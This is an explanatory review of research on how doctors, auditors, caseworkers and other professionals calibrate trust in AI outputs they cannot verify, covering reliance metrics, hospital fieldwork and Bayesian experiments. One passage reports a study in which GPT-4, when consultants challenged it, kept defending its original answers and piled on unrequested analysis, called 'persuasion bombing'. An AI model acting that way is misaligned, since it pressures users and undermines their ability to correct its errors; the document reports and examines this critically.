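# Professionals' skepticism toward AI outputs they cannot verify, and its effect on trust calibration

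## What is an unverifiable output, and what is calibrated trust?

Doctors, auditors, caseworkers, lawyers and engineers increasingly work with AI systems that recommend or draft decisions for them. They often have to decide whether to follow an output before they can find out if it is right. Many give such outputs little weight, which sometimes protects them from an error but sometimes leads them to reject a correct answer. The same people may also accept a wrong output on another occasion. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, treat both mistakes as problems of trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do.

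In a hypothetical case, an auditor has to sign off a bank's accounts by Friday. The bank has set aside 30 million euros for loans it expects customers not to repay. Her firm's AI model puts the expected losses at 42 million, with no explanation. If 42 million is about right, the accounts understate the bank's expected losses and she should not sign. If the figure is wrong and she acts on it, she will push the bank into booking a further 12 million in losses that it has no reason to expect.

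Verifying an output means checking it against evidence that does not come from the AI. For an auditor, an output is unverifiable in practice when she cannot get that evidence with the time and resources she has.

### Four obstacles to checking

One obstacle is opacity. She cannot see why the model produced 42 million, or which loans drove the figure up. But an opaque output can still be checkable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that answers whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check it, but if it also highlights a route, the person can trace it quickly without knowing how the AI found it. Conversely, a reader may see how an output was produced and still be unable to check it. When software highlights the words behind its verdict on a suspicious review, the reader usually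 has no way to tell whether the verdict is correct.

Another obstacle is time, because the auditor signs on Friday and the bank's customers will repay or default over the next few years. Even the eventual losses won't fully show whether the estimate was good, since 42 million was an expected value and an unforeseen recession can make a good estimate look bad. In some jobs the decision itself removes the evidence, as when a caseworker takes a child into care and never learns what would have happened at home.

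Experts also disagree about the correct answer to some questions. Two experienced auditors with the same files might arrive at 33 million and 40 million, each using a defensible method, and waiting would not show who was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the outputs of generative AI, which produces text or images, often have no fixed correct answer, and that their value can differ between groups of users.

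Finally, checking an output may take as long as doing the work. The auditor's team could rebuild the estimate from the loan files in two weeks, but then the AI would have saved them no time. Fok and Weld compare useful advice to a solution of an NP-complete problem, which probably takes exponential time to find but is fast to check. Sometimes a check can confirm only one of the possible answers. A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but if the proposed route fails, there may still be another.

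Legal work has the same imbalance. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates errors of commission in AI-drafted documents from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation because it appears on the page. If the draft omits a controlling precedent, nothing on the page points to the gap, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

Most real outputs can be partly checked, so they fall between the highlighted maze and the bare number. The auditor might spend an afternoon checking the ten largest loans, which would be useful even though it could not confirm the total.

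AI may be weaker on the work that people find hardest to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They ask whether AI can automate AI research, and in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarizes similar results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

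The likely mechanism, according to the summary, is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution. Developers find it harder to apply where success is less clearly defined. Whatever prevents a professional from checking an output may therefore also have made the AI harder to train for that task. This is inferred from AI research, and neither Kapoor and colleagues nor METR tested loan-loss estimates. Even if an AI is worse at auditing than at coding, it could still be better at auditing than the auditor.

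### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery, provides the standard definitions. It defines trust as an attitude, the belief-based feeling that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. With AI advice, trust is mainly an expectation that the outputs will be right. Reliance is behavior, so the auditor relies on the model if she acts on the 42 million, whatever she feels about it.

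Lee and See treat trust as an attitude within a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. The auditor may therefore distrust the model but still use its figure because she has no time to produce another, or trust it but reject the figure because her own name goes on the opinion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Asking people about their trust is thus a poor substitute for observing their behavior.

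Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Both terms are relative to the system, so low trust in a bad system is well calibrated. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had earlier defined terms for operators' behavior. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting capabilities it has. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of installing them.

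A single level of trust can match a system's average performance and still be too coarse to help. Lee and See therefore add resolution, how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The auditor's model might be good on mortgages and bad on loans to shipping companies. If she holds one level of trust for both, she will trust the shipping figures too much and the mortgage figures too little.

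Even if her trust is finely calibrated, so that she knows the model is right eight times in ten on loans of exactly this type, she still does not know whether this estimate is one of the eight. Telling right outputs from wrong ones is a separate ability, called discrimination, and it requires some clue to which outputs are wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognize, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, there is no such clue, and the most accurate policy is to always follow the AI if it is right more often than the person, and never follow it if it is right less often.

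Automation bias, one of two terms for lopsided reliance that recur in this literature, means giving an automated recommendation too much weight against other evidence. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users who defer to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. The auditor would show automation bias if she saw proof that a large borrower had repaid its loan but still kept the model's loss estimate for it.

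Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 in people who avoided algorithms after seeing them err. An auditor who rejects an algorithm's figure of 42 million is not showing algorithm aversion if she would reject the same figure from a colleague just as quickly. She may still be showing automation neglect, which means giving the automated figure too little weight relative to her own information.

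### Two rates of error

Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. A person can fail at it in two ways, and each has its own rate:

Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Zero is the best score on both. The separate denominators matter because a low number of mistakes can hide overreliance. If an AI is right 95 times in 100, a person who accepts everything makes only five mistakes but has an overreliance rate of 100 percent, because they accept all five wrong outputs. A person who rejects everything gets a perfect overreliance score and the worst possible underreliance score, so the two rates have to be read together.

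Schemmer and colleagues object that these rates give people credit for coincidences. If the auditor had already arrived at 42 million on her own, her acceptance of the model's figure shows nothing about how she handles advice. They therefore use a two-step procedure. The person decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. Only cases in which the person and the AI start out in disagreement count, and the researchers compute two proportions from them:

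Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the person ended up right ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person stayed right ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. In a yes-or-no task, 1 minus RAIR is a strict underreliance rate, and 1 minus RSR is a strict overreliance rate.

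Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The classifier that advised them was 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among people who saw the advice with no explanation, RAIR was 29.6 percent and RSR was 71.9 percent. The researchers read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, and the low RAIR as severe underreliance.

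When the AI contradicted them, participants kept their own answer about 70 percent of the time if they were wrong and about 72 percent of the time if they were right. These rates are nearly the same, so participants discriminated very poorly between cases where they were right and cases where they were wrong. Either vigilance or plain stubbornness could produce an RSR of 72 percent.

The two-step procedure has limitations. Schoeffer and colleagues note that a first guess can anchor the second, and that many real decisions include no independent judgment before the AI's advice arrives. If the auditor opens the file with the 42 million already on the screen, we can't know what she would have said without it.

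### Agreement is not calibration

A simpler measure is how often people follow the AI's recommendations. It requires only a log of recommendations and final decisions, but it does not measure calibration or appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two people each follow 80 of the 100. One follows all the right recommendations and overrides the wrong ones, and so makes 100 correct decisions. The other follows 60 of the right ones and all 20 wrong ones, and so makes only 60 correct decisions.

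The framework of Schoeffer and colleagues shows that how often people agree with an AI does not determine how much they improve on its accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, the AI's accuracy consists of the right outputs that people follow plus the right outputs that they override. The accuracy of the final decisions consists of the right outputs followed plus the wrong outputs overridden. Subtracting the first from the second gives what the person adds, which is the number of wrong outputs overridden minus the number of right outputs overridden.

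Researchers have not settled on a replacement. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases, got 729 results, and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behavior. Ten of the 22 took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, scoring every final decision against the correctness of the advice. Ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took a "dominance" view, assessing whether the technology's influence improved or damaged the person's judgment. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Those counts understate how common such measures are, because the review excluded studies that reported only measures of this kind.

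The terminology can mislead. Under the dominance view, a person who starts out wrong and adopts correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", which is contradictory if overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula for over-reliance that divides by all cases of initial disagreement, including those in which the AI was right, so the same data can produce a much lower figure than the rate defined above. Readers need to check the denominators before comparing percentages across studies. The review also finds that experiments have concentrated on overreliance and somewhat neglected underreliance, the error that skeptical professionals are more likely to make.

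A score for appropriate reliance can mislead, because when most advice is right, people can raise their score just by following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, found that adding explanations raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on people's willingness to follow the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

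### Rates without an answer key

Computing either error rate requires knowing which outputs were right, so experimenters choose tasks with known answers. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, knew which hotel reviews were fake because crowd workers had written the fake ones to order. The participants also make these experiments less like professional work, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly crowd workers.

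Most of the obstacles to checking the model's estimates also make it harder for the audit firm to measure an auditor's calibration. Opacity is the exception, since a supervisor who knew the true losses could score the auditor's decisions without understanding the model. But the true losses are known only after the loans have run their course, and by then the firm may well have replaced the model, so the rates will describe a tool that nobody uses. Where experts disagree, the rates depend on whose opinion serves as the truth, and one partner can count an override as a catch while another counts it as a blunder. Cost limits the firm to checking a sample, and if staff check only the estimates that looked odd to them, they will never count the errors that looked normal.

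In law, professionals may be required to understand AI tools better than the available evidence allows. In 2026 New York's court system issued a model rule, which judges may adopt, requiring people who use AI in court filings to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams, who works at one of the state's appellate courts, interprets this as a duty to calibrate trust and lists what a lawyer would need to know to meet it, which is how often a given tool fails on a given task, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to catch the failure. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but only at single points in time and with methods too different to compare. They do not measure how serious the errors are or how easy they are to detect.

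## What do professionals do when an AI disagrees with them and gives no reasons?

Fieldwork shows real decisions, but usually without the known correct answers that can let experiments like the one with hotel reviews score reliance exactly. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists, the doctors who diagnose from medical images, at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments, taking notes on over 1,000 cases and holding 33 interviews.

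Each department had an AI tool for one diagnosis: lung cancer, breast cancer or bone age. All three tools used neural networks and performed close to the level of radiologists in published studies. None gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own judgment, opened the AI's result, and then wrote the final report. Schemmer and colleagues use the same order to measure reliance in the laboratory.

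The tool and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed. In all three departments, this made the radiologists less certain at first, and some wondered whether the mistake was their own. Their next steps differed by department.

### Lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small growth that may be cancerous. It appears as a small white circle on a CT scan, which consists of hundreds of cross-sectional images and can contain hundreds of similar circles that are normal tissue or bone. Radiologists therefore worry about missing a nodule, especially behind a rib. They tell a nodule from a blood vessel by scrolling through the neighboring images, because a vessel continues from one image to the next while a nodule stops abruptly.

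The AI tool circled each spot it classified as a nodule, but nothing on the screen explained why it had circled some spots and not others. Sometimes it left out a nodule that the radiologist had found, but more often it circled spots that the radiologist had not identified as nodules.

The radiologists could still examine the spot. They zoomed in, scrolled back and forth, changed the contrast and looked for the same spot on older scans. Dr. T found three marks he had not expected. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr. F checked two unexpected marks and recognized both as normal bone protruding into the picture. He rejected them and became more confident in his report.

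Radiologists in this department regularly changed their minds in this way, and they came to depend on the tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, phoned when she got no answer, and worked on another case while she waited. She then went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the tool. She said it occasionally picked up something real that she had looked at and missed.

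With these checks, the radiologists tested the tool's claim against the scan without learning how the tool worked, just as one can check a highlighted route through a maze without knowing how it was found.

### Breast cancer

The mammography tool also marked locations, using different symbols for masses, calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and both together. The breast radiologists glanced at the marks and dismissed most of them. Dr. G described "blowing off" marks on scars and on calcifications that had not changed for years. Dr. C could not work out why the tool had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical.

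The radiologists also followed up any area that worried them, even if the tool had not marked it. Dr. I said that nobody could cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked the area. When the tool marked an area that had not worried them, they rarely became concerned.

Part of the reason was time, since each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, at under three minutes per case. The tool also gave little help with what they found hardest. Lung radiologists struggled mainly to find nodules and had fairly explicit criteria for judging them afterwards, while breast radiologists struggled more to decide whether an abnormality was malignant. A mammogram often could not settle that, because malignant tissue can closely resemble healthy tissue, so looking harder at a marked spot might only raise a question they had already considered. Further imaging or a biopsy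 could help, but it meant calling the patient back.

The department had used the tool for several years, and most of its radiologists had concluded that it marked too much. Dr. B acknowledged that it detected tiny calcifications better than she did, but said it also marked all kinds of irrelevant ones.

### Bone age

Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is, and doctors use it when considering growth hormone treatment. The radiologist compares an x-ray of the child's hand with a reference book that shows one standard image for each year of age. The AI tool gave a more precise figure, such as 11 years 8 months, with a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", and entered both into the draft report.

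The pediatric radiologists had welcomed the tool because matching patterns seemed an ideal job for a computer. In published studies, its classifications of cases as normal or abnormal matched those of pediatric radiologists in over 95 percent of test cases. Yet at Urbanside, its bone-age estimates roughly agreed with the radiologists' in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be true because two estimates a year apart may both fall within the normal range.

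Dr. D estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. To find out why, she could only recheck the x-ray and the reference book. She saw nothing new and kept her estimate. Her colleagues rarely changed theirs either. They speculated about which bones the tool was using, and Dr. D said they might disagree with it if it relied on the wrist.

Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the algorithm could map the parts of the x-ray that mattered most to a result, but the hospital had not installed this feature. A map would have shown Dr. D whether the tool was using the wrist, but not whether the boy's bone age was closer to 8 or 10.

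### Interrogation practices

The lung radiologists used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", in which experts relate their own knowledge claims to the AI's. The expert first works out what the AI's result could be referring to, then accepts it, overrules it or combines it with her own view.

Lebovitz and colleagues call use of this kind "engaged augmentation". Engagement does not require agreement, so Dr. F was engaged when he rejected both marks. In "unengaged" use, the professional opens the result but ignores or accepts it without relating it to her own judgment. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that this is closer to automation than to collaboration. That description fits unexamined acceptance, but the cases they recount from the breast and bone-age departments are dismissals. A radiologist who dismisses the tool's result diagnoses much as she did before the tool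 arrived, except that she now opens the result as well.

Interrogation is a form of verification, because professionals compare the AI's output with older scans and neighboring images, which do not come from the AI. The comparison can also give them a clue about whether that particular output is wrong.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three conditions help explain why only one department did this. Professionals need time, further evidence to consult, and a belief that the tool adds something to their own abilities. Bone-age radiologists lacked the evidence, while breast radiologists had very little time and thought the tool added little. General attitudes toward AI do not explain the difference, as all three departments were positive about adopting it. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways.

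The lung radiologists were also under strong pressure to work quickly, but they thought the checks were worth the time. Dr. F said he knew his own limitations and that the tool made nodules stand out. But the radiologists' belief in the tool may have come partly from checking its marks. Radiologists who investigate the marks will sometimes find a nodule they missed, so they have more chances to learn that the tool was right than those who dismiss the marks at a glance. An observer who arrives years after a tool's introduction cannot easily tell whether the belief or the checking came first.

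Interrogation takes time, and the tools made work slower in all three departments, even on simple cases. Radiologists consult a colleague only when they are in particular doubt, but these tools gave an opinion on every case. Vendors promote AI as a way to save time. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy a tool for that reason may press radiologists to work faster, and so discourage the checking that makes it useful.

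### What one hospital cannot show

The three departments differed in disease, type of image, workload and tool, and three cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The breast radiologists may have ignored their tool because it was less useful than the others. Its published accuracy is weak evidence against this, since a tool can be accurate in a study and inaccurate on another hospital's patients.

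The researchers also lacked the long-term health records that would show who was right. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back because of a suspicious area the tool had not marked. A week later, Dr. L examined new images and judged the area benign. If the first radiologist had followed the tool, the woman might have avoided the second visit. But Dr. L could also have been wrong, and nobody knew how the patient would fare over the following years. The study therefore cannot show whether ignoring the tool harmed patients, protected them or made no difference.

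The same uncertainty applies to the lung department, which is easy to read as the success story. When Dr. T added two nodules to his report, he may have caught an early cancer or sent a healthy patient for unnecessary scans. Lebovitz and colleagues show that lung radiologists took the AI's results into account, which is different from showing that their diagnoses improved. They describe how often radiologists changed their minds in words such as "regularly" and "rarely", so even the size of the AI's influence is uncertain. (Experiments that measure how much weight experts give to AI advice address this more directly.)

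Urbanside is also a wealthy hospital with leading specialists and strict regulation. Lebovitz and colleagues expect unengaged use to be more common at hospitals with fewer resources, but they did not study any.

### Where accuracy figures come from

One of Urbanside's AI research leaders thought explanations were unnecessary because users would accept a tool once they had seen it perform well. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a companion study, examines how well a hospital can judge a tool's performance. The study followed 23 managers at Urbanside, most of them practicing radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools over 11 months.

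The managers began with a standard measure called AUC, which summarizes how well a model separates two groups, such as malignant and benign cases. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A bone-age tool had a reported 0.989, and a mammography tool had 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists scored. The managers then ran pilot studies in their own departments, and none of the five tools met their expectations. A tool for outlining brain tumors included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumor.

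To find out why, the managers looked at the "ground truth", the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. For the bone-age tool, it was the average of three pediatric radiologists' opinions, so the 0.989 measured agreement with those three people. Urbanside's pilot compared the tool with the average of two of its own radiologists' opinions, and those two may have learned a different method. When the tool and the two radiologists differed, there was no independent measurement to show which was right. One manager, Nadia, admitted having no idea how good the hospital's own experts were at the task.

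The mammography tool had a firmer basis because its developers used biopsy results, but the comparison with radiologists was its weak point. To make the comparison even, the developers had radiologists read each mammogram without the patient's earlier images. In practice, radiologists consider it malpractice not to look at those images. The tool's 0.11 advantage was therefore over radiologists who could not use one of their basic methods.

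Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between "know-what", the answers experts give, and "know-how", the practices they use to reach an answer they can defend. Developers train a model on labels that record the answers but not the practices, such as comparing images over several years or ordering another scan.

Despite their doubts about the ground truth, the managers took three of the five tools forward. They reasoned that existing methods for assessing bone age and brain tumors were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might help. The third tool sorted chest x-rays by urgency, and the managers tolerated its errors because radiologists would still make every diagnosis. When the ground truth is poor, experts who disagree with an AI have as much reason to doubt their own judgment as the AI's reported accuracy.

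### Child-welfare workers and an unexplained score

A radiologist can at least look at the spot an AI has marked, but child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, get only a number. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses administrative records to score the case from 1 to 20, where 20 means a high risk that authorities will later remove the child from home. A call screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors.

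The county had deliberately told workers little about how the tool reached its scores, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. So the workers experimented. They placed informal bets on what a score would be and discussed surprising scores with colleagues. Some calculated a score with a family member left out, then added the person back and compared the two.

These methods resemble interrogation, except that the workers were testing the model instead of the case. Many of their theories matched factors the tool used. But workers also thought that more people on a report always meant a higher score, when the model gives the number of children a negative weight. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on repeated runs, with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this made some workers distrust the tool altogether.

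Workers mostly used what they knew about the family to decide whether to follow a score. In one case they overrode a high score because the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another they opened an investigation despite a low score, because the caller had described a worrying visiting relative whom the score did not account for. They also discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

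According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county intended the score to help when the call was insufficient or inconclusive. Kawakami and colleagues observed workers who often did the reverse, using the call to correct the score. Outcome data would be needed to tell whether the families were better off.

In some of the disagreements, the tool and the worker could both have been right. The tool predicts events over two years, while many workers saw their job as deciding whether a child was safe now. A teenager who skips school might have a long family history that raises the score and still be in no immediate danger.

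Workers also sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. If the score was 18 or higher, a supervisor who did not want an investigation had to override it and justify the decision in writing. An internal team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and several workers believed there was an unspoken limit. An investigation that follows a high score may therefore reflect pressure from management as much as trust in the tool.

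Allegheny's experience complicates speculation by Lebovitz and colleagues that professionals might question AI results more if they had to explain why they overruled them. Its designers had the same hope when they required written reasons for disagreeing, but the workers found the task tedious and doubted that anyone used their comments. Requiring reasons only for disagreement also makes it easier to agree.

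### Checking without understanding

Professionals can also stop noticing that a tool is opaque. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years with four groups at an investment bank that used software to structure and process financial data. All four had ways of confirming that an analysis was trustworthy, but these did not necessarily involve understanding the calculations.

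In some groups, junior bankers ran the analysis and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both ranks took the algorithms for granted. In the other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. Bankers in these groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect the outcome.

The AI's opacity was hard for the radiologists to overlook because its output contradicted a view they had already formed. The bankers' software helped produce the analysis, so they may have had no earlier judgment for it to contradict. Anthony's findings suggest that the division of work also matters. If one person produces a result and another interprets it, each may assume that the other has dealt with the steps in between.

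### Can a professional question a chatbot?

Dr. D could not ask the bone-age tool why it had chosen a figure near 10, but she could ask a chatbot. Recent fieldwork suggests that asking adds a new kind of work. *Configuration Work* (2025), a seven-month study of four cohorts of eight workers and about 600 of their conversations with chatbots, found that people had to put considerable effort into making a general system usable in a particular job. *Context Collapse* (2026), based on interviews and prompting exercises with 15 professionals in fields including medicine, law and semiconductor design, also found that users had to do extra work to get what they needed, because the tools did not fit the professional context. As with the radiologists, this effort could take up the time that the AI was supposed to save.

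The most direct evidence on questioning a chatbot comes from a study of management consultants who used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on a business problem. The researchers, who include Lifshitz-Assaf from the hospital studies, examined what happened when consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* counts 132 such attempts and says that GPT-4 responded to each by arguing further for its original answer instead of correcting it. The summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sometimes produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

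Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants, while Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, report 72. Downes objects that the model is old. Systems released in 2026 may respond differently to a challenge. Downes also doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that defended its recommendation was not necessarily defending an error.

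The study covered one model and one kind of task, which is too little to support Lifshitz-Assaf's claim, quoted by MIT Sloan, that the findings compromise the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture" (having a person review what an AI produces). The study does show a weakness in reviewing an AI's claim by questioning the AI, because the reply comes from the same source as the claim. A model that changed its answer whenever a consultant objected would be no more informative, because it would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones.

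Software engineers can often check an unexplained AI answer by running the code. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software practitioners. Some turned to a chatbot before documentation or colleagues, but said they still verified its output. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how carefully people check.

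In other cases, a chatbot's answer helps most when it points the professional to evidence she can check herself. The auditor with the 42 million estimate could ask which loans account for most of the difference from the bank's figure, then pull those files. If she asks only whether the model is sure, she may get several persuasive paragraphs and still have nothing to check them against.

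## How much weight do experts give AI compared with other evidence?

The fieldwork at Urbanside did not establish how much an AI's results changed the radiologists' estimates, or how much they should have. Experiments with doctors have since measured the change and compared it with the one prescribed by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability.

### How far a result should move an estimate

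The rule is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 75 percent is odds of 3. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly anyone believes the claim.

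Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of a urinary tract infection. She uses a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent, so 80 of every 100 infected patients test positive. Its specificity is 60 percent, so 60 of every 100 uninfected patients test negative and the other 40 test positive. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient (80 against 40), which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. A positive result therefore raises the odds of infection from 1 to 2, and the probability from 50 to 67 percent.

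The test is negative for 20 of every 100 infected patients and 60 of every 100 uninfected ones, a ratio of one third, so a negative result lowers the probability of infection from 50 to 25 percent. A negative result should lower the doctor's estimate by 25 points and a positive one should raise it by only 17, because this test is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one.

### The Grether model

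People often depart from Bayes' rule, and in 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a model to describe how. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI advice. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and the model puts a weight on each part:

Log-odds after seeing the AI's output = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log-odds from one's own information

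If b and d are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. If b is 0, the person ignores the AI. A doctor with a b of 0.5 and a d of 1 uses the square root of the likelihood ratio instead of the ratio itself. If her estimate starts at 50 percent, it rises to about 59 percent after a positive result, when it should rise to 67, or falls to about 37 percent after a negative one, when it should fall to 25.

A weight d below 1 pulls the person's own estimate toward 50 percent. With a d of 0.5, a doctor who privately thinks an infection is 20 percent likely will report 33 percent, even if the AI's output carries no information. If the person's own estimate is already 50 percent, d has no effect because the log-odds are zero.

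Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than other evidence (b > d), and automation neglect as giving it less (b < d). Because these definitions only compare the two weights, a doctor who gives both the AI and the other evidence a weight of 0.5 shows neither, even though she underreacts to both.

People can also go wrong by treating their own evidence and the AI's as independent when the two overlap, an error Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. For example, a radiologist and an AI that examine the same X-ray may both react to the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the AI's output as a separate opinion, she counts the shadow twice.

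### The same accuracy under two labels

Doctors might give an AI little weight because they think it is inaccurate. To separate the effect of the source from that of its accuracy, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians the test described above and varied only its source. The physicians came from more than a fifth of the country's clinics.

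Each physician read six short cases of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Laboratory confirmation takes two to four days, so doctors usually decide on antibiotics without it. The physicians estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe. They then saw a positive or negative result and made the estimate and the decision again.

The result came from a dipstick for 193 participants, chosen at random, and from a hypothetical AI tool for the other 179. The dipstick is a familiar strip that detects signs of white blood cells in urine, while the AI tool predicts the laboratory result from the patient's records and the dipstick. Both groups read that their source had a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 60 percent, so the same result should have changed their judgments equally.

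The dipstick moved estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI moved them by 7.6 points less, a reduction of 41 percent.

Much of the gap came from physicians who hardly used the AI. Huang and colleagues found that 34.1 percent of physicians in the AI group moved their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7 percent in the dipstick group. Those who ignored the AI resembled its users in age, sex and prescribing record, but their clinics relied more on telephone consultations and used microscopes less.

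Huang and colleagues also estimated the Grether weights, with separate values of b for positive and negative results. The last two columns below show what a physician who starts at 50 percent would conclude under those weights.

| Source | b, positive result | b, negative result | Estimate after a positive | Estimate after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick, all physicians | 1.07 | 1.12 | 68% | 23% |
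| AI, all physicians | 0.87 | 0.55 | 65% | 35% |
| AI, only physicians who used it | 1.26 | 0.77 | 71% | 30% |

The physicians came very close to Bayes' rule when they revised their estimates after a dipstick result. After an AI result, they moved their estimates about 15 points in either direction, as if a negative result were no more informative than a positive one. Most of their underreaction to the AI was therefore an underreaction to negative results.

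The average weight of 0.87 on a positive AI result describes few of the physicians. About a third gave the AI almost no weight, while the rest gave a positive result more weight than it deserved. The physicians who used the AI put a weight of only 0.82 on their own prior estimate, so by Agarwal and colleagues' definition they showed automation bias toward positive results. A hospital that saw only the average might encourage its doctors to use the tool a little more, which might help those who ignored it but not those who already overreacted to positive results.

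Huang and colleagues attribute the lopsided response to training. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test, and on the dipstick specifically, helps rule a condition out. The physicians had the same two percentages for the AI but no ready-made rule for interpreting them. Fear of missing an infection could also make a doctor give a negative result less weight. Huang and colleagues doubt this explanation because such a doctor should revise an estimate less after a negative result than after a positive one, and the physicians revised theirs equally. But a negative result should have changed their estimates more, so a moderate fear of missing infections could also have produced equal revisions.

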